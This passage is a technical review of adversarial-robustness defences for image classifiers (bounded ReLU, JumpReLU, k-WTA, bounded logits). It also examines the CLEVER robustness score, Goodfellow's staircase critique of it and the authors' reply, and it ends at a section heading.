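On CIFAR-10, adding the cap to the noise reduced accuracy under all five attacks, by between 1.7 and 4.3 points. On MNIST, the cap reduced accuracy under three attacks and raised it by 0.16 points under the other two. Zantedeschi and colleagues wrote that on CIFAR-10 their methods consistently did better than the other defences they tested. That is true of noise alone, but the undefended network did even better against DeepFool, the JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Those three attacks make small changes that barely cross the boundary of the network they target, so they transfer badly to other networks, and we can learn little from them about any of the networks here.

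In the paper's own results, most of the gain therefore came from the noise. The cap helped one network against one attack, but in the combined tests its effect was small and usually negative.

### The attack of November 2017

Zantedeschi and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack only in transfer tests. Their reported accuracies under direct attack all came from FGSM, with or without a random first step. A few months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the defence directly with their own attack in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description, with a cap of 1 and the same noise levels.

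They then applied their existing L2 attack without any modification. For each of the first 1,000 test images they picked a wrong class at random as the target. The attack succeeded every time on every network. The mean L2 distortions, with the increase over the undefended network, were:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Cap | 2.14 (+5%) | 0.58 (+4%) |
| Noise | 2.66 (+30%) | 0.66 (+18%) |
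| Noise and cap | 2.58 (+26%) | 0.67 (+20%) |

The paper's text reports a 30% increase in distortion for the full defence on MNIST, but according to its table, noise alone produced that increase. Adding the cap to the noise changed the distortion by −3% on MNIST and +2% on CIFAR-10.

This table shows the effect of the cap alone, which the original study had measured only with FGSM at a fixed step size. An increase of 4% or 5% is hard to distinguish from chance. The same paper also tested MagNet and APE-GAN, two defences that use a second network to clean up each image before classification. Each defence was compared with its own undefended network. Fooling the three undefended CIFAR-10 networks, including the one in the bounded ReLU test, took mean changes of 0.30, 0.43 and 0.56. Ordinary differences in architecture and training thus nearly doubled the change required, while the cap added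 0.02. The undefended network in the bounded ReLU test also required a larger change than the network protected by MagNet (0.45).

The gain from noise is larger and appears on both datasets, so it is more likely to be real. It is also modest, which fits the flat-boundary calculation, since the undefended networks already had mean distortions well beyond 3σ. But each distortion is an upper bound on the minimum, and the attack could have come closer to that minimum on some networks than on others.

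Zantedeschi and colleagues claimed that the defence would force attackers to make visible changes, in some cases turning the image into nonsense, but not that it would stop every attack. On CIFAR-10, attacking the defended network took an L2 change of 0.67. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, that alters each by about 0.012, or three of the 255 steps in brightness, compared with between two and three steps for the undefended network. On MNIST, the change was about 23 steps per pixel with the defence and about 19 without it. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the adversarial examples were no easier to see than those for an undefended network.

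An attack designed in 2016 worked unchanged because it uses differences between logits, and the cap limits the hidden neurons but not the logits. As long as enough neurons in each layer are between their two limits, these differences have a usable gradient. Distillation had made FGSM fail by saturating the softmax. Here FGSM seems to have been misleading mainly because it takes a single step, and so gives a poor upper bound on the distortion needed when the boundary is curved. On MNIST, the full defence raised the distortion by 133% when measured with FGSM, but by 26% when measured with the better attack. One measure is relative to the image and untargeted while the other is absolute and targeted, but this is unlikely to account for a fivefold difference.

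The 100% success rate applies only to the rebuilt networks, which may have been less robust than the originals. Still, the defence consists of one line of code for the cap and one for the noise, which leaves little room for error in rebuilding it. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, also found that bounded ReLU performed poorly in preliminary tests, though they published no figures.

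The original claim has persisted despite these results. *MeanSparse* (2024), which proposes another robustness method, describes bounded ReLU as having "shown robustness improvements in standard training scenarios". CLEVER's higher robustness ratings for the capped networks separately supported that view.

### Other changes to the activation function

Several later defences altered the activation function in other ways, and their results show how easily such a change can disturb an attack. Erichson and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, which acts at the lower end of the range. It removes weak signals by returning zero for any input up to a threshold κ, and it leaves larger inputs unchanged. A trained network can use it without retraining.

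On CIFAR-10, Erichson and colleagues tested it in a WideResNet, a wide version of the ResNet, with κ = 0.07. They ran seven steps of PGD and seven of DeepFool, and up to 1,000 steps of a trust-region attack, which they used as a faster substitute for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The PGD column gives accuracy, and the other two give the mean change needed relative to the size of the image:

| Training | Activation | PGD | DeepFool (L2) | Trust region |
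|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 0.37% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary | JumpReLU | 0.95% | 18.5% | 1.9% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 60.43% | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial | JumpReLU | 67.89% | 43.8% | 6.1% |

JumpReLU made the ordinary network ten times as robust when measured with DeepFool, but the improvement was less than half when measured with the trust-region attack. Erichson and colleagues acknowledged that the trust-region attack was stronger, but still counted the DeepFool results as a major success. DeepFool relies on a linear approximation of the network, which JumpReLU makes unreliable by jumping from 0 to κ. Seven steps of PGD reduced accuracy to below 1%, so without adversarial training JumpReLU gave almost no protection at that size of perturbation. Erichson and colleagues also found that PGD needed more steps to reach the same success rate against JumpReLU. They regarded this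 as a benefit because it takes an attacker more time, but it doesn't increase the minimum distortion.

Borji (2020) tried an even simpler defense in *Harnessing adversarial examples with a surprisingly simple defense*. He trained networks with ordinary ReLU and multiplied its slope by a constant at test time. With slopes of 10 and 100, FGSM and PGD had no effect on his MNIST network. DeepFool remained as effective as before, as did StepLL, a one-step attack aimed at the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

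This is consistent with inflated logits. Borji's MNIST network applied the steeper function in three layers, so a slope of 10 would multiply its logits by 1,000 if the neurons had no bias terms. Logits that large would saturate the softmax. By Katzir and Elovici's derivation, an attack that raises the loss of the correct class would then fail, but a targeted attack could still work. Borji himself suspected that the method hid gradients, though he thought they became too large. When he made adversarial examples on a second network trained to imitate the first, accuracy fell sharply.

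k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) made the disruption of gradients its explicit goal. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed keeping the k largest outputs of each layer and setting the rest to zero. Suppose a layer produces 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, and k is 2. If the last value rises to 4.91, it passes through, and the neuron at 4.9 suddenly drops to zero. In a deep network such jumps are so frequent that the gradient at one point says little about the output a short distance away. Xiao and colleagues wanted a network whose adversarial examples would be "evasive rather than eliminated".

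"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 0.031 per pixel. Its activation function, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), kept only the largest 10% of each layer's outputs. Under the most damaging of five attacks on each network, accuracy was 0.0% with ReLU and 13.1% with k-WTA after ordinary training, and 43.6% and 50.7% after adversarial training. The paper argued that no attacker could approximate k-WTA smoothly in every layer without the errors building up. It also reported that transfer attacks did less damage than direct ones, and took this as evidence that k-WTA lacked the usual weakness of defenses that hide gradients.

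Florian Tramèr and co-authors defeated k-WTA in 2020 with an adaptive attack. The defence's jumps make the loss jagged over very short distances, but over longer ones it still has to rise towards the wrong classes. An attacker can therefore evaluate the loss at many points around the image and estimate the general direction of increase from those values, without using the network's gradient. Xiao and colleagues' comparison of direct and transfer attacks couldn't rule out such an attack, because both kinds can be much weaker than the best one available.

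### Bounded functions and stronger attacks

Bounded ReLU limits the hidden neurons, but a network can also limit its logits. This has the opposite effect to distillation, because bounded logits can't grow until the softmax saturates. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested a function resembling tanh for this purpose. The attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with changes of at most 0.15 per pixel on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

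| Network | Training | Accuracy, ordinary logits | Accuracy, bounded logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, MNIST | Ordinary | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Deeper, MNIST | Ordinary | 31.6% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Small, MNIST | Adversarial | 91.8% | 92.3% |

The large gains occur only on MNIST and only without adversarial training. They also warrant caution, because a function like tanh flattens near its limits and can weaken gradients there even though the softmax no longer does. For the small network, a targeted version of the attack reduced the gain from 16.7 points to 12.8. With adversarial training, the bound added half a point.

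*Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations* (2019) also proposes an activation with a limited range, and reports better results than earlier defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10 across six white-box attacks. It argues that the sigmoid and tanh, which have an upper limit like bounded ReLU, share ReLU's weakness of responding to inputs far from any training data, which would mean that capping the output isn't enough for robustness.

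Recent studies mostly test new activation functions in adversarially trained networks, which already have some robustness. This makes the differences between functions smaller and the quality of the attack even more important. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven functions in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks and found ordinary ReLU the best choice, but measured robustness only with FGSM. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reported the best results with Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, but still found ReLU a good choice. *RCR-AF* (2025) describes a smooth function that did better than ReLU and Swish under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which also used AutoAttack, reports that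 a component that strengthens or weakens a network's activations improved robustness but slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

The most systematic of these studies suggests that a hard cap is an unpromising shape for an activation function. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) tested a family of smooth functions and varied their sharpest bend, measured by the largest value of the second derivative, from 1 to 50. Under AutoAttack with changes of at most 8/255, adversarially trained networks were most robust when this value was between 4 and 10. The result held for two architectures, three training methods, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Yu and colleagues attributed the lower robustness with sharper bends to a less even loss surface during training.

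ReLU has a corner at zero, in effect an infinitely sharp bend, and bounded ReLU adds another at t. If the trend extended to corners, the extra one would be a disadvantage. This is an extrapolation, because every function in the family is smooth and has no upper limit. Yu and colleagues also trained only one network for each setting.

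## The CLEVER score and its verdict on the two defences

Weng and colleagues designed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) to estimate a lower bound on the minimum distortion without running an attack.

The CLEVER score was published in 2018, after the Carlini-Wagner attack had succeeded against both defences. It was higher for distilled networks on both datasets and for the bounded ReLU network on MNIST, which Weng and colleagues took as evidence that the defences worked. How strong that evidence is depends on how much of the score is backed by proof.

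### The theorem

Let c be the class that a network predicts for an image x₀, and let j be any other class. The margin is the difference between their outputs:

$$g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$$

The network prefers c to j as long as the margin is positive, so an attacker who wants class j has to bring it down to zero. How far the attacker must move the image depends on how fast the margin can fall. The Lipschitz constant L_j is the limit on that rate:

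$$|g_j(x) - g_j(y)| \le L_j\,\|x-y\|_p$$

Put the altered image x₀ + δ in place of x, and the original in place of y. The margin of the altered image is then at least

$$g_j(x_0) - L_j\,\|\delta\|_p$$

This stays positive as long as δ is smaller than the original margin divided by L_j. Applying the same reasoning to every other class gives the theorem. The network's answer cannot change if

$$\|\delta\|_p < \min_{j\neq c}\; \frac{f_c(x_0)-f_j(x_0)}{L_j}$$

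The right-hand side is a certified lower bound on the minimum distortion if the constants are correct. For a smooth function, L_j is the largest norm of the margin's gradient. When the change is measured in the Lp norm, the gradient is measured in the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 (*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). For L2 changes, the gradient norm is also L2. For L-infinity changes, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because every pixel can change at once and the effects add up.

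The steepest slope over all possible inputs is usually far too large to give a useful bound. Weng and colleagues therefore use the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope within a distance R of the image. The slope could be steeper farther away, so the guarantee can't extend beyond R, and the bound is the smaller of R and the ratio above. Hein and Andriushchenko had already derived a bound of this kind in 2017, but could compute it only for networks with one hidden layer.

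The proof needs an extra step for ReLU networks, because the gradient doesn't exist at a corner of the activation function. Along any straight line away from the image, the network's output has a finite number of corners and a well-defined slope everywhere between them. Weng and colleagues apply the bound to each stretch between corners and add up the results. They prove this for ordinary ReLU, but bounded ReLU adds only one more corner per neuron, so the same argument covers it.

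### From the theorem to a score

Finding the local constant means finding the steepest point in a ball with one dimension for each number in the image. That is 784 dimensions for MNIST, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for the ImageNet networks, which is too many to search exhaustively. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes the exact calculation as NP-complete, which in practice rules it out for large networks.

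A simple alternative is to compute the gradient at many random points and keep the largest norm. This can never exceed the true maximum and will usually fall short of it by an unknown amount. Weng and colleagues tried to estimate the shortfall with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Its central theorem concerns the largest value in each of many batches of random numbers. If the distribution of these maxima settles into a stable shape as the batches grow, that shape belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit, which suits a slope that can't exceed some maximum. The probability that a batch maximum is at most y is

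$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y<a$$

and 1 for any larger y. Here b sets the spread and c the shape (it is no longer a class), while a is the end point, the value that no maximum can exceed. CLEVER uses the fitted end point as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.

For one image and one target class, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Compute the margin between the predicted class and the target class.
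2. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R around the image.
3. Compute the gradient of the margin at each point and take its norm.
4. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 500 batch maxima.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and read off its end point.
7. Divide the margin by the end point. If the result is above R, return R instead.

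Weng and colleagues set R = 5 throughout. The untargeted score is the smallest result from running the whole calculation for each of the other classes.

Suppose the predicted class leads the target by 3 and the fitted end point is 2.4. The score is 3/2.4 = 1.25, which is below the cap of 5. If no slope in the ball is steeper than 2.4, no change smaller than 1.25 can make the two classes tie. The smallest change that makes them tie could be much larger, because the margin may not fall at its steepest rate throughout. If another class trails by 4 and has an end point of 4, its score is 1.0. The untargeted score would then be 1.0, even though that class started farther behind.

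Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both the margin and the gradient norms by 100, so dividing one by the other leaves the score unchanged. Distillation's large logits therefore can't raise the score on their own, as long as the calculation uses logits and keeps enough numerical precision. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defences, describes a version of CLEVER that works on the logits.

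Computing one CLEVER score, for one image and one target class, takes 512,000 gradients in 500 batches. On a single graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, a small ImageNet network, and 8.9 seconds for the larger Inception-v3, so one score would take about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

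### The estimated step

The theorem is proven, and the network's outputs give the margin directly, but the end point is an estimate. If it is too low, the score is too high and the guarantee fails. In the worked example, if the true constant were 3, the theorem would guarantee only 1.0, so a score of 1.25 would be 25% too high. Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also describes the method as having a soundness problem.

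A comparison in the CLEVER paper shows that the choice of estimator matters a great deal. An older method, from Wood and Zhang (1996), also uses extreme value theory but samples the slope between pairs of points instead of the gradient at each point. Both methods put their estimate into the same proven formula. For the plain MNIST network and the least likely target class, the older method gave an average L2 bound of 9.947, while CLEVER gave 1.257. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded with a distortion of 2.377, so the older method's bound was clearly too high. It underestimates the steepest slope because, in hundreds of dimensions, the line between two random points almost never runs in the steepest direction.

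CLEVER samples gradients at points in a ball around an image, and in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. If the points are uniform in an L2 ball of radius 5, as the paper describes, half of them lie more than 4.99 from an MNIST image, and practically none lie within 4. Attacks on the plain networks succeeded at mean distances of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. The sampled gradients therefore mostly describe the network at distances larger than an attack needs.

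Weng and colleagues checked whether the maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between an observed distribution and a fitted one. Across 11 networks, the share of cases with no significant mismatch ranged from 93.3%, for the capped MNIST network, to 100%. When they varied the number of batches from 50 to 500, the scores of most MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks barely changed. The exception was the capped MNIST network, so its score may not have settled even at 500 batches.

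These test results are limited evidence that the curve fits. The test used the same 500 maxima that the curve was fitted to, which makes a mismatch harder to detect. The test is also most sensitive in the middle of a distribution, while the score depends entirely on the upper end.

The theory also has a gap for ReLU networks. The gradient of such a network is constant within each of its linear pieces, so its norm can take only a finite number of values. For example, a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of three neurons has at most seven pieces. The maximum of a large enough batch then equals the largest possible norm, and the reverse Weibull distribution no longer applies. Practical networks have so many pieces that the distribution can look smooth, but the method then relies more on the observed fit than on the theorem about maxima.

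CLEVER's estimate is often good when it can be checked against a reliable answer. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER's Lipschitz constants with those from a validated method, whose results are guaranteed. CLEVER's were about 1% too low on average, which would make a score about 1% too high. But there were outliers, including one during the training of a ReLU network with 3,000 neurons, when CLEVER's estimate jumped to about 127 at a single point and stayed below 4 at all the others. The validated method showed that the jump was an error, which would have made the network look far less robust than it was. CLEVER's output alone could not have confirmed the mistake.

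Later in 2018, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues) added a second version of the theorem for twice-differentiable functions. The new score still relies on extreme value theory for the unknown constant, so it is also an estimate.

### The scores of the defended networks

Weng and colleagues tested a seven-layer convolutional network with the same structure as one that Carlini and Wagner had attacked. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained one version without a defence, one with defensive distillation and one with bounded ReLU. They don't give the distillation temperature or the cap's cut-off t. They describe the bounded ReLU defence only as a change of activation function and don't mention noisy training images, so their results appear to concern the cap alone.

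The untargeted tests used 100 images per dataset and skipped any that the network misclassified. The table shows the mean L2 score, the mean L2 change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed, and the difference from the plain network:

| Network | CLEVER score | Difference | Carlini-Wagner distortion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 0.721 | | 1.500 | |
| MNIST, distilled | 0.865 | +20% | 1.548 | +3% |
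| MNIST, capped | 0.833 | +16% | 1.337 | −11% |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 0.072 | | 0.195 | |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.130 | +81% | 0.285 | +46% |
| CIFAR-10, capped | 0.045 | −38% | 0.159 | −18% |

Three of the four defended networks achieved better CLEVER scores. The exception was bounded ReLU on CIFAR-10, where both the score and the attack distortion fell, and the paper's main text describes the defence as ineffective there. The abstract omits this exception, stating that networks with either defence "indeed achieve better CLEVER scores".

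The capped MNIST network's score was 16% higher than the plain network's, but the attack needed an 11% smaller change to fool it. The paper doesn't discuss this discrepancy. The two results are compatible, because a lower bound can rise while an upper bound falls. But the paper treats the higher score as a sign of greater resilience, and the attack result suggests the opposite.

Even if every score were a valid lower bound, none of these comparisons would show whether a defence worked. The mean minimum distortion would lie between 0.721 and 1.500 for the plain MNIST network and between 0.865 and 1.548 for the distilled one. The true means could therefore be 1.4 without distillation and 0.9 with it, or the reverse. The bounds would prove an improvement only if the defended network's lower bound exceeded the plain network's upper bound, and no defended network in the table comes close.

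A higher score can also mean that the lower bound has moved closer to an unchanged minimum distortion. The ratio of attack distortion to score shows how much the gap between the bound and the minimum can vary. On MNIST, it is 2.1 for the plain network, 1.8 for the distilled one and 1.6 for the bounded-ReLU one. On CIFAR-10, it ranges from 2.2 to 3.5. For the single-hidden-layer networks that Weng and colleagues tested, one on each dataset, the ratios were only 1.4 and 1.2.

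These differences are large enough to change rankings. The plain convolutional network was the second most robust of the four MNIST networks under the attack, behind the distilled one, but the least robust by the CLEVER score. It scored 0.721, compared with 0.819 for the single-layer network, which the attack fooled with a mean change of only 1.113. The two rankings agreed more closely on CIFAR-10, where only the top two networks changed places.

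The L-infinity results follow the same pattern on MNIST. The score was 11% higher with distillation and 14% higher with the cap. The iterated form of FGSM, the better of the two attacks in this norm, needed changes 2% smaller with distillation and 1% smaller with the cap than on the plain network. These attack figures are coarse, because Weng and colleagues tried only eight values of ε, with none between 0.1 and 0.3. All three means lie between 0.283 and 0.288, just under 0.3, so the test could have missed real differences. On CIFAR-10 the score doubled from 0.002 to 0.004 with distillation and halved to 0.001 with the cap. These scores have only one significant digit, so the true ratios could be quite different.

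Weng and colleagues also suggested using the score to judge attacks, because an attack distortion far above the score may mean that a better attack exists. The plain MNIST network had an L-infinity score of 0.057 and an attack distortion of 0.288. A better attack probably did exist, since a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack designed for that norm had already reached the easiest target class with a mean change of 0.13 on a network of the same structure. But a loose lower bound can produce the same gap, and the score can't show which explanation is right.

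### A lower bound above the upper bound

The targeted tests used 500 images per dataset and three target classes for each image. The top-2 class has the second-highest probability and is usually the easiest to reach. The least likely class has the lowest probability, and the remaining target is random. Each cell gives the mean L2 value for the plain network, then for the defended one:

| Defence and dataset | Target | CLEVER score | Carlini-Wagner distortion |
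|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, MNIST | Top-2 | 0.987 → 1.330 (+35%) | 1.504 → 1.542 (+3%) |
| | Random | 1.227 → 1.340 (+9%) | 2.005 → 2.240 (+12%) |
| | Least likely | 1.257 → 1.532 (+22%) | 2.377 → 2.644 (+11%) |
| Capped, MNIST | Top-2 | 0.987 → 1.583 (+60%) | 1.504 → 1.404 (−7%) |
| | Random | 1.227 → 2.565 (+109%) | 2.005 → 1.923 (−4%) |
| | Least likely | 1.257 → 3.312 (+163%) | 2.377 → 2.349 (−1%) |
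| Distilled, CIFAR-10 | Top-2 | 0.123 → 0.220 (+79%) | 0.188 → 0.296 (+57%) |
| | Random | 0.146 → 0.307 (+110%) | 0.372 → 0.624 (+68%) |
| | Least likely | 0.156 → 0.347 (+122%) | 0.836 → 2.065 (+147%) |
| Capped, CIFAR-10 | Top-2 | 0.123 → 0.052 (−58%) | 0.188 → 0.152 (−19%) |
| | Random | 0.146 → 0.103 (−29%) | 0.372 → 0.303 (−19%) |
| | Least likely | 0.156 → 0.140 (−10%) | 0.836 → 0.407 (−51%) |

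The capped MNIST network shows the largest increase in the score, 163%, but that increase is unreliable. For the least likely target, the mean score is 3.312, while the attack reached that class with a mean distortion of 2.349. If every score were a valid lower bound, the mean score couldn't exceed the mean distortion. It does so by 0.963, so some of the scores must be far too high. The mean score also exceeds the mean distortion for random targets (2.565 against 1.923) and top-2 targets (1.583 against 1.404).

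This network also has the poorest fit to the reverse Weibull distribution, and its score is the most sensitive to the number of batches. This may be because capped neurons have a slope of zero above the cut-off, which makes the gradients at distant sample points smaller than those near the image.

The untargeted figures for the same network looked plausible, with a mean score of 0.833 and a mean distortion of 1.337. An untargeted score is the smallest of nine targeted scores, so it excludes estimates that are far too high as long as the estimate for at least one class is reasonable or too low. This makes the untargeted score safer to use, but a plausible untargeted score is not evidence that the targeted scores are sound.

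The undefended single-layer networks had the same problem as bounded ReLU. For the top-2 class, their mean L2 scores exceeded the mean attack distortions: 1.383 against 1.128 on MNIST, and 0.599 against 0.262 on CIFAR-10. Their scores hardly depended on the target class. On CIFAR-10 they were 0.620 for the least likely class and 0.599 for the top-2 class, although the attack needed a change about four times as large for the least likely class. The paper notes that the score is below the attack distortion "in most cases" but doesn't examine the exceptions on these two datasets.

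Weng and colleagues counted invalid scores image by image for only three ImageNet networks. For Inception-v3, the L2 score exceeded the Carlini-Wagner distortion on 25% of images with the least likely target, 23% with a random target and 15% with the top-2 target. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, the share was never above 4%. Averages can hide these errors. With the least likely target, the average score for Inception-v3 was 0.524, below the average distortion of 0.628, even though a quarter of the individual scores were too high.

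Weng and colleagues point out that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. However, the percentages are minimums, because an attack can show that a score is too high only by finding a change smaller than the score. When they instead used the iterated FGSM, which finds much larger L2 changes, the share of scores shown to be too high was 0% for all three networks.

### How close the attacks came to the minimum

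At least one of the attack figures in these tables is well above the smallest change that would fool the network. On the distilled CIFAR-10 network with the least likely target, the Carlini-Wagner attack used a mean L2 change of 2.065, while iterated FGSM reached the same targets with 1.540. Iterated FGSM doesn't try to keep the L2 norm small, so it should have used a larger change, as it did in every other comparison on the convolutional networks.

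With the better attack for each network, the defence appears to raise the required change from 0.836 to 1.540, an increase of 84% instead of 147%. The true increase could be smaller still, because in the original tests of the Carlini-Wagner attack, a distilled CIFAR-10 network of the same structure needed a mean change of only 0.92 for the hardest target.

A short search is a likely cause. Weng and colleagues ran the attack for 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on MNIST, while the original tests allowed 10,000 in each round. They used the same number for the plain and distilled networks, which would overstate the effect of distillation if distillation slows the search.

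The iterated FGSM results show that defensive distillation does make some searches for adversarial examples slower. The attack fooled every other network on every image within 50 steps, but needed 250 steps on the distilled CIFAR-10 network and 500 on the distilled MNIST network. After 500 steps, the mean L-infinity change on the distilled MNIST network was 0.283, compared with 0.288 for the plain network after 50. The values of ε were too coarse for a precise comparison, but any advantage the distilled network had at 50 steps had essentially disappeared. Stopping the evaluation at 50 steps would have made the distilled networks look more robust than they were.

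### The size of the gains

Weng and colleagues presented their scores as support for the two defences, but the improvements are of a different order from those first reported. In the table, the scores and attack distortions are the untargeted L2 figures:

| Defence and dataset | First reported gain in distortion | CLEVER score | Carlini-Wagner distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, MNIST | +790% | +20% | +3% |
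| Distillation, CIFAR-10 | +556% | +81% | +46% |
| Bounded ReLU, MNIST | +133% (with noise) | +16% | −11% |
| Bounded ReLU, CIFAR-10 | none reported | −38% | −18% |

The first column isn't strictly comparable with the others because Papernot and colleagues counted altered features instead of measuring L2 distance. For bounded ReLU, a fairer comparison is with the 7% that the cap added to the effect of noise in Zantedeschi and colleagues' tests.

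The attack results are stronger evidence than the CLEVER scores against gains of several hundred per cent in the L2 norm. The scores estimate a lower bound on the minimum distortion, which can rise well above that bound even if the bound hardly moves. The attacks give an upper bound, which rises by only 3% and so leaves much less room for gains that large.

Of the four cases, distillation on CIFAR-10 has the strongest evidence of improved robustness, since the score and the attack distortion both increased for every kind of target. Even there, the score differed more between undefended architectures than between the distilled and undistilled versions of one network. The undefended single-layer network scored 0.219, three times the score of the undefended convolutional network and well above that of the distilled one. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

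The absolute changes are also tiny. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, the average attack amounts to 1.3 brightness steps out of 255 on the distilled network and 0.9 on the plain one.

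## How the CLEVER score can overestimate robustness

A CLEVER score is too high when the method underestimates the steepest slope, as it must have done for some images on the capped MNIST network. In April 2018, Goodfellow illustrated one way this can happen by constructing a fragile network whose sampled gradients are all zero.

### The staircase

Goodfellow's example takes an ordinary undefended network g and rounds every pixel before g receives it:

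$$h(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ceil}(cx)}{c}, \qquad f(x) = g(h(x))$$

The function ceil rounds up to the next whole number, and c is the number of steps between 0 and 1. With c = 255, h leaves an image with the usual 256 brightness levels unchanged, so f is as accurate as g. But h is flat between its steps, and a random point has zero probability of landing exactly on a step. All 512,000 gradients that CLEVER collects would therefore be zero, and it would give f the highest possible score, as if f were a constant function.

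An example with a single pixel shows how much the score can overestimate robustness. Let c = 10 and let the margin of the predicted class be 0.25 − h(x), where h(x) is the rounded pixel. At x = 0.15, the rounded pixel is 0.2 and the margin is 0.05. Just above x = 0.2, the rounded pixel becomes 0.3, the margin becomes −0.05 and the predicted class changes. The minimum distortion is therefore 0.05. But the slope is zero everywhere except at the steps, so the score's formula divides the margin by zero and the score takes its cap of 5.

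CLEVER's theorem does not cover this function, because a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, so the theorem applies. A sampled point is less likely to land on a ramp if the ramps are narrower.

For images, the ramps have to be extremely narrow for CLEVER to miss them. In Goodfellow's illustration, they fill a fifth of each step, so at a random point about 157 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels would lie on ramps. The slope of h is 5 there, so CLEVER would measure larger gradients for h than for g. The full calculation samples about 400 million pixel values. To keep all of them off the ramps with 99% probability, the ramps could fill only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of each step, which would make their slope 40 billion.

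The theorem would then guarantee a distance of practically zero, while the score would be 5. The true distance is between the two. Rounding moves each pixel by at most 1/255, so f is nearly as robust as g. An evaluator would learn very little about this network even from a perfect estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

### Rounding and saturation

Goodfellow's other arguments concern the computer that calculates the score. Because it stores numbers with a limited number of digits, the output of any program changes in small jumps. Strictly speaking, every function on a computer is therefore either constant or not Lipschitz continuous, and the theorem's conditions never hold.

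His more practical example was the sigmoid, an activation function that levels off at 0 and 1. When the input to a sigmoid unit is large, the slope can be so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero. Brendel and Bethge had already reported in 2017 that this saturation interfered with attack-based tests. It would also make the CLEVER score too high, because the function would appear flat and therefore robust.

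CLEVER also can't detect such a failure, so a high score may result from either a robust network or a numerical error. Goodfellow acknowledged that an evaluator who knows what is destroying the gradients, such as the staircase, might still get a reasonable estimate by removing it. He concluded that CLEVER has the same flaw as attack-based tests, because gradient masking makes both overestimate the change needed to fool a network.

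### The reply

In the notes to their released code, *CLEVER* (2018), Weng and colleagues called Goodfellow's comments "inappropriate and not applicable to our paper". They answered in more detail later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They pointed out that the original theorem covers ReLU networks and functions with continuous derivatives, and the staircase is neither.

Weng and colleagues have the better argument about rounding. CLEVER computes slopes by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation in the network. For x² at x = 1, this returns the correct slope of 2. Rounding would matter if CLEVER instead compared the outputs at two nearby points. In 32-bit arithmetic 1 + 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1, so comparing the outputs at 1 and 1 + 10⁻⁸ would give a slope of 0. Automatic differentiation requires full access to the network, but Weng and colleagues intended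 the score for designers who have it.

However, they claimed the score would be reasonable "unless backpropagation fails", and it does fail when units saturate. They answered that CLEVER avoids saturated units because it uses the logits. Using the logits removes the softmax at the end of the network but not any saturating units in the hidden layers. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, tanh(x) rounds to exactly 1 once x exceeds about 9, so a program that computes its slope as 1 − tanh²(x) gets zero.

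Weng and colleagues also argued that CLEVER samples so many randomly altered images that some would probably lie outside a masked region around the original. This argument holds if the masked region is small, but the staircase is flat throughout the ball from which CLEVER samples.

### The second-order score

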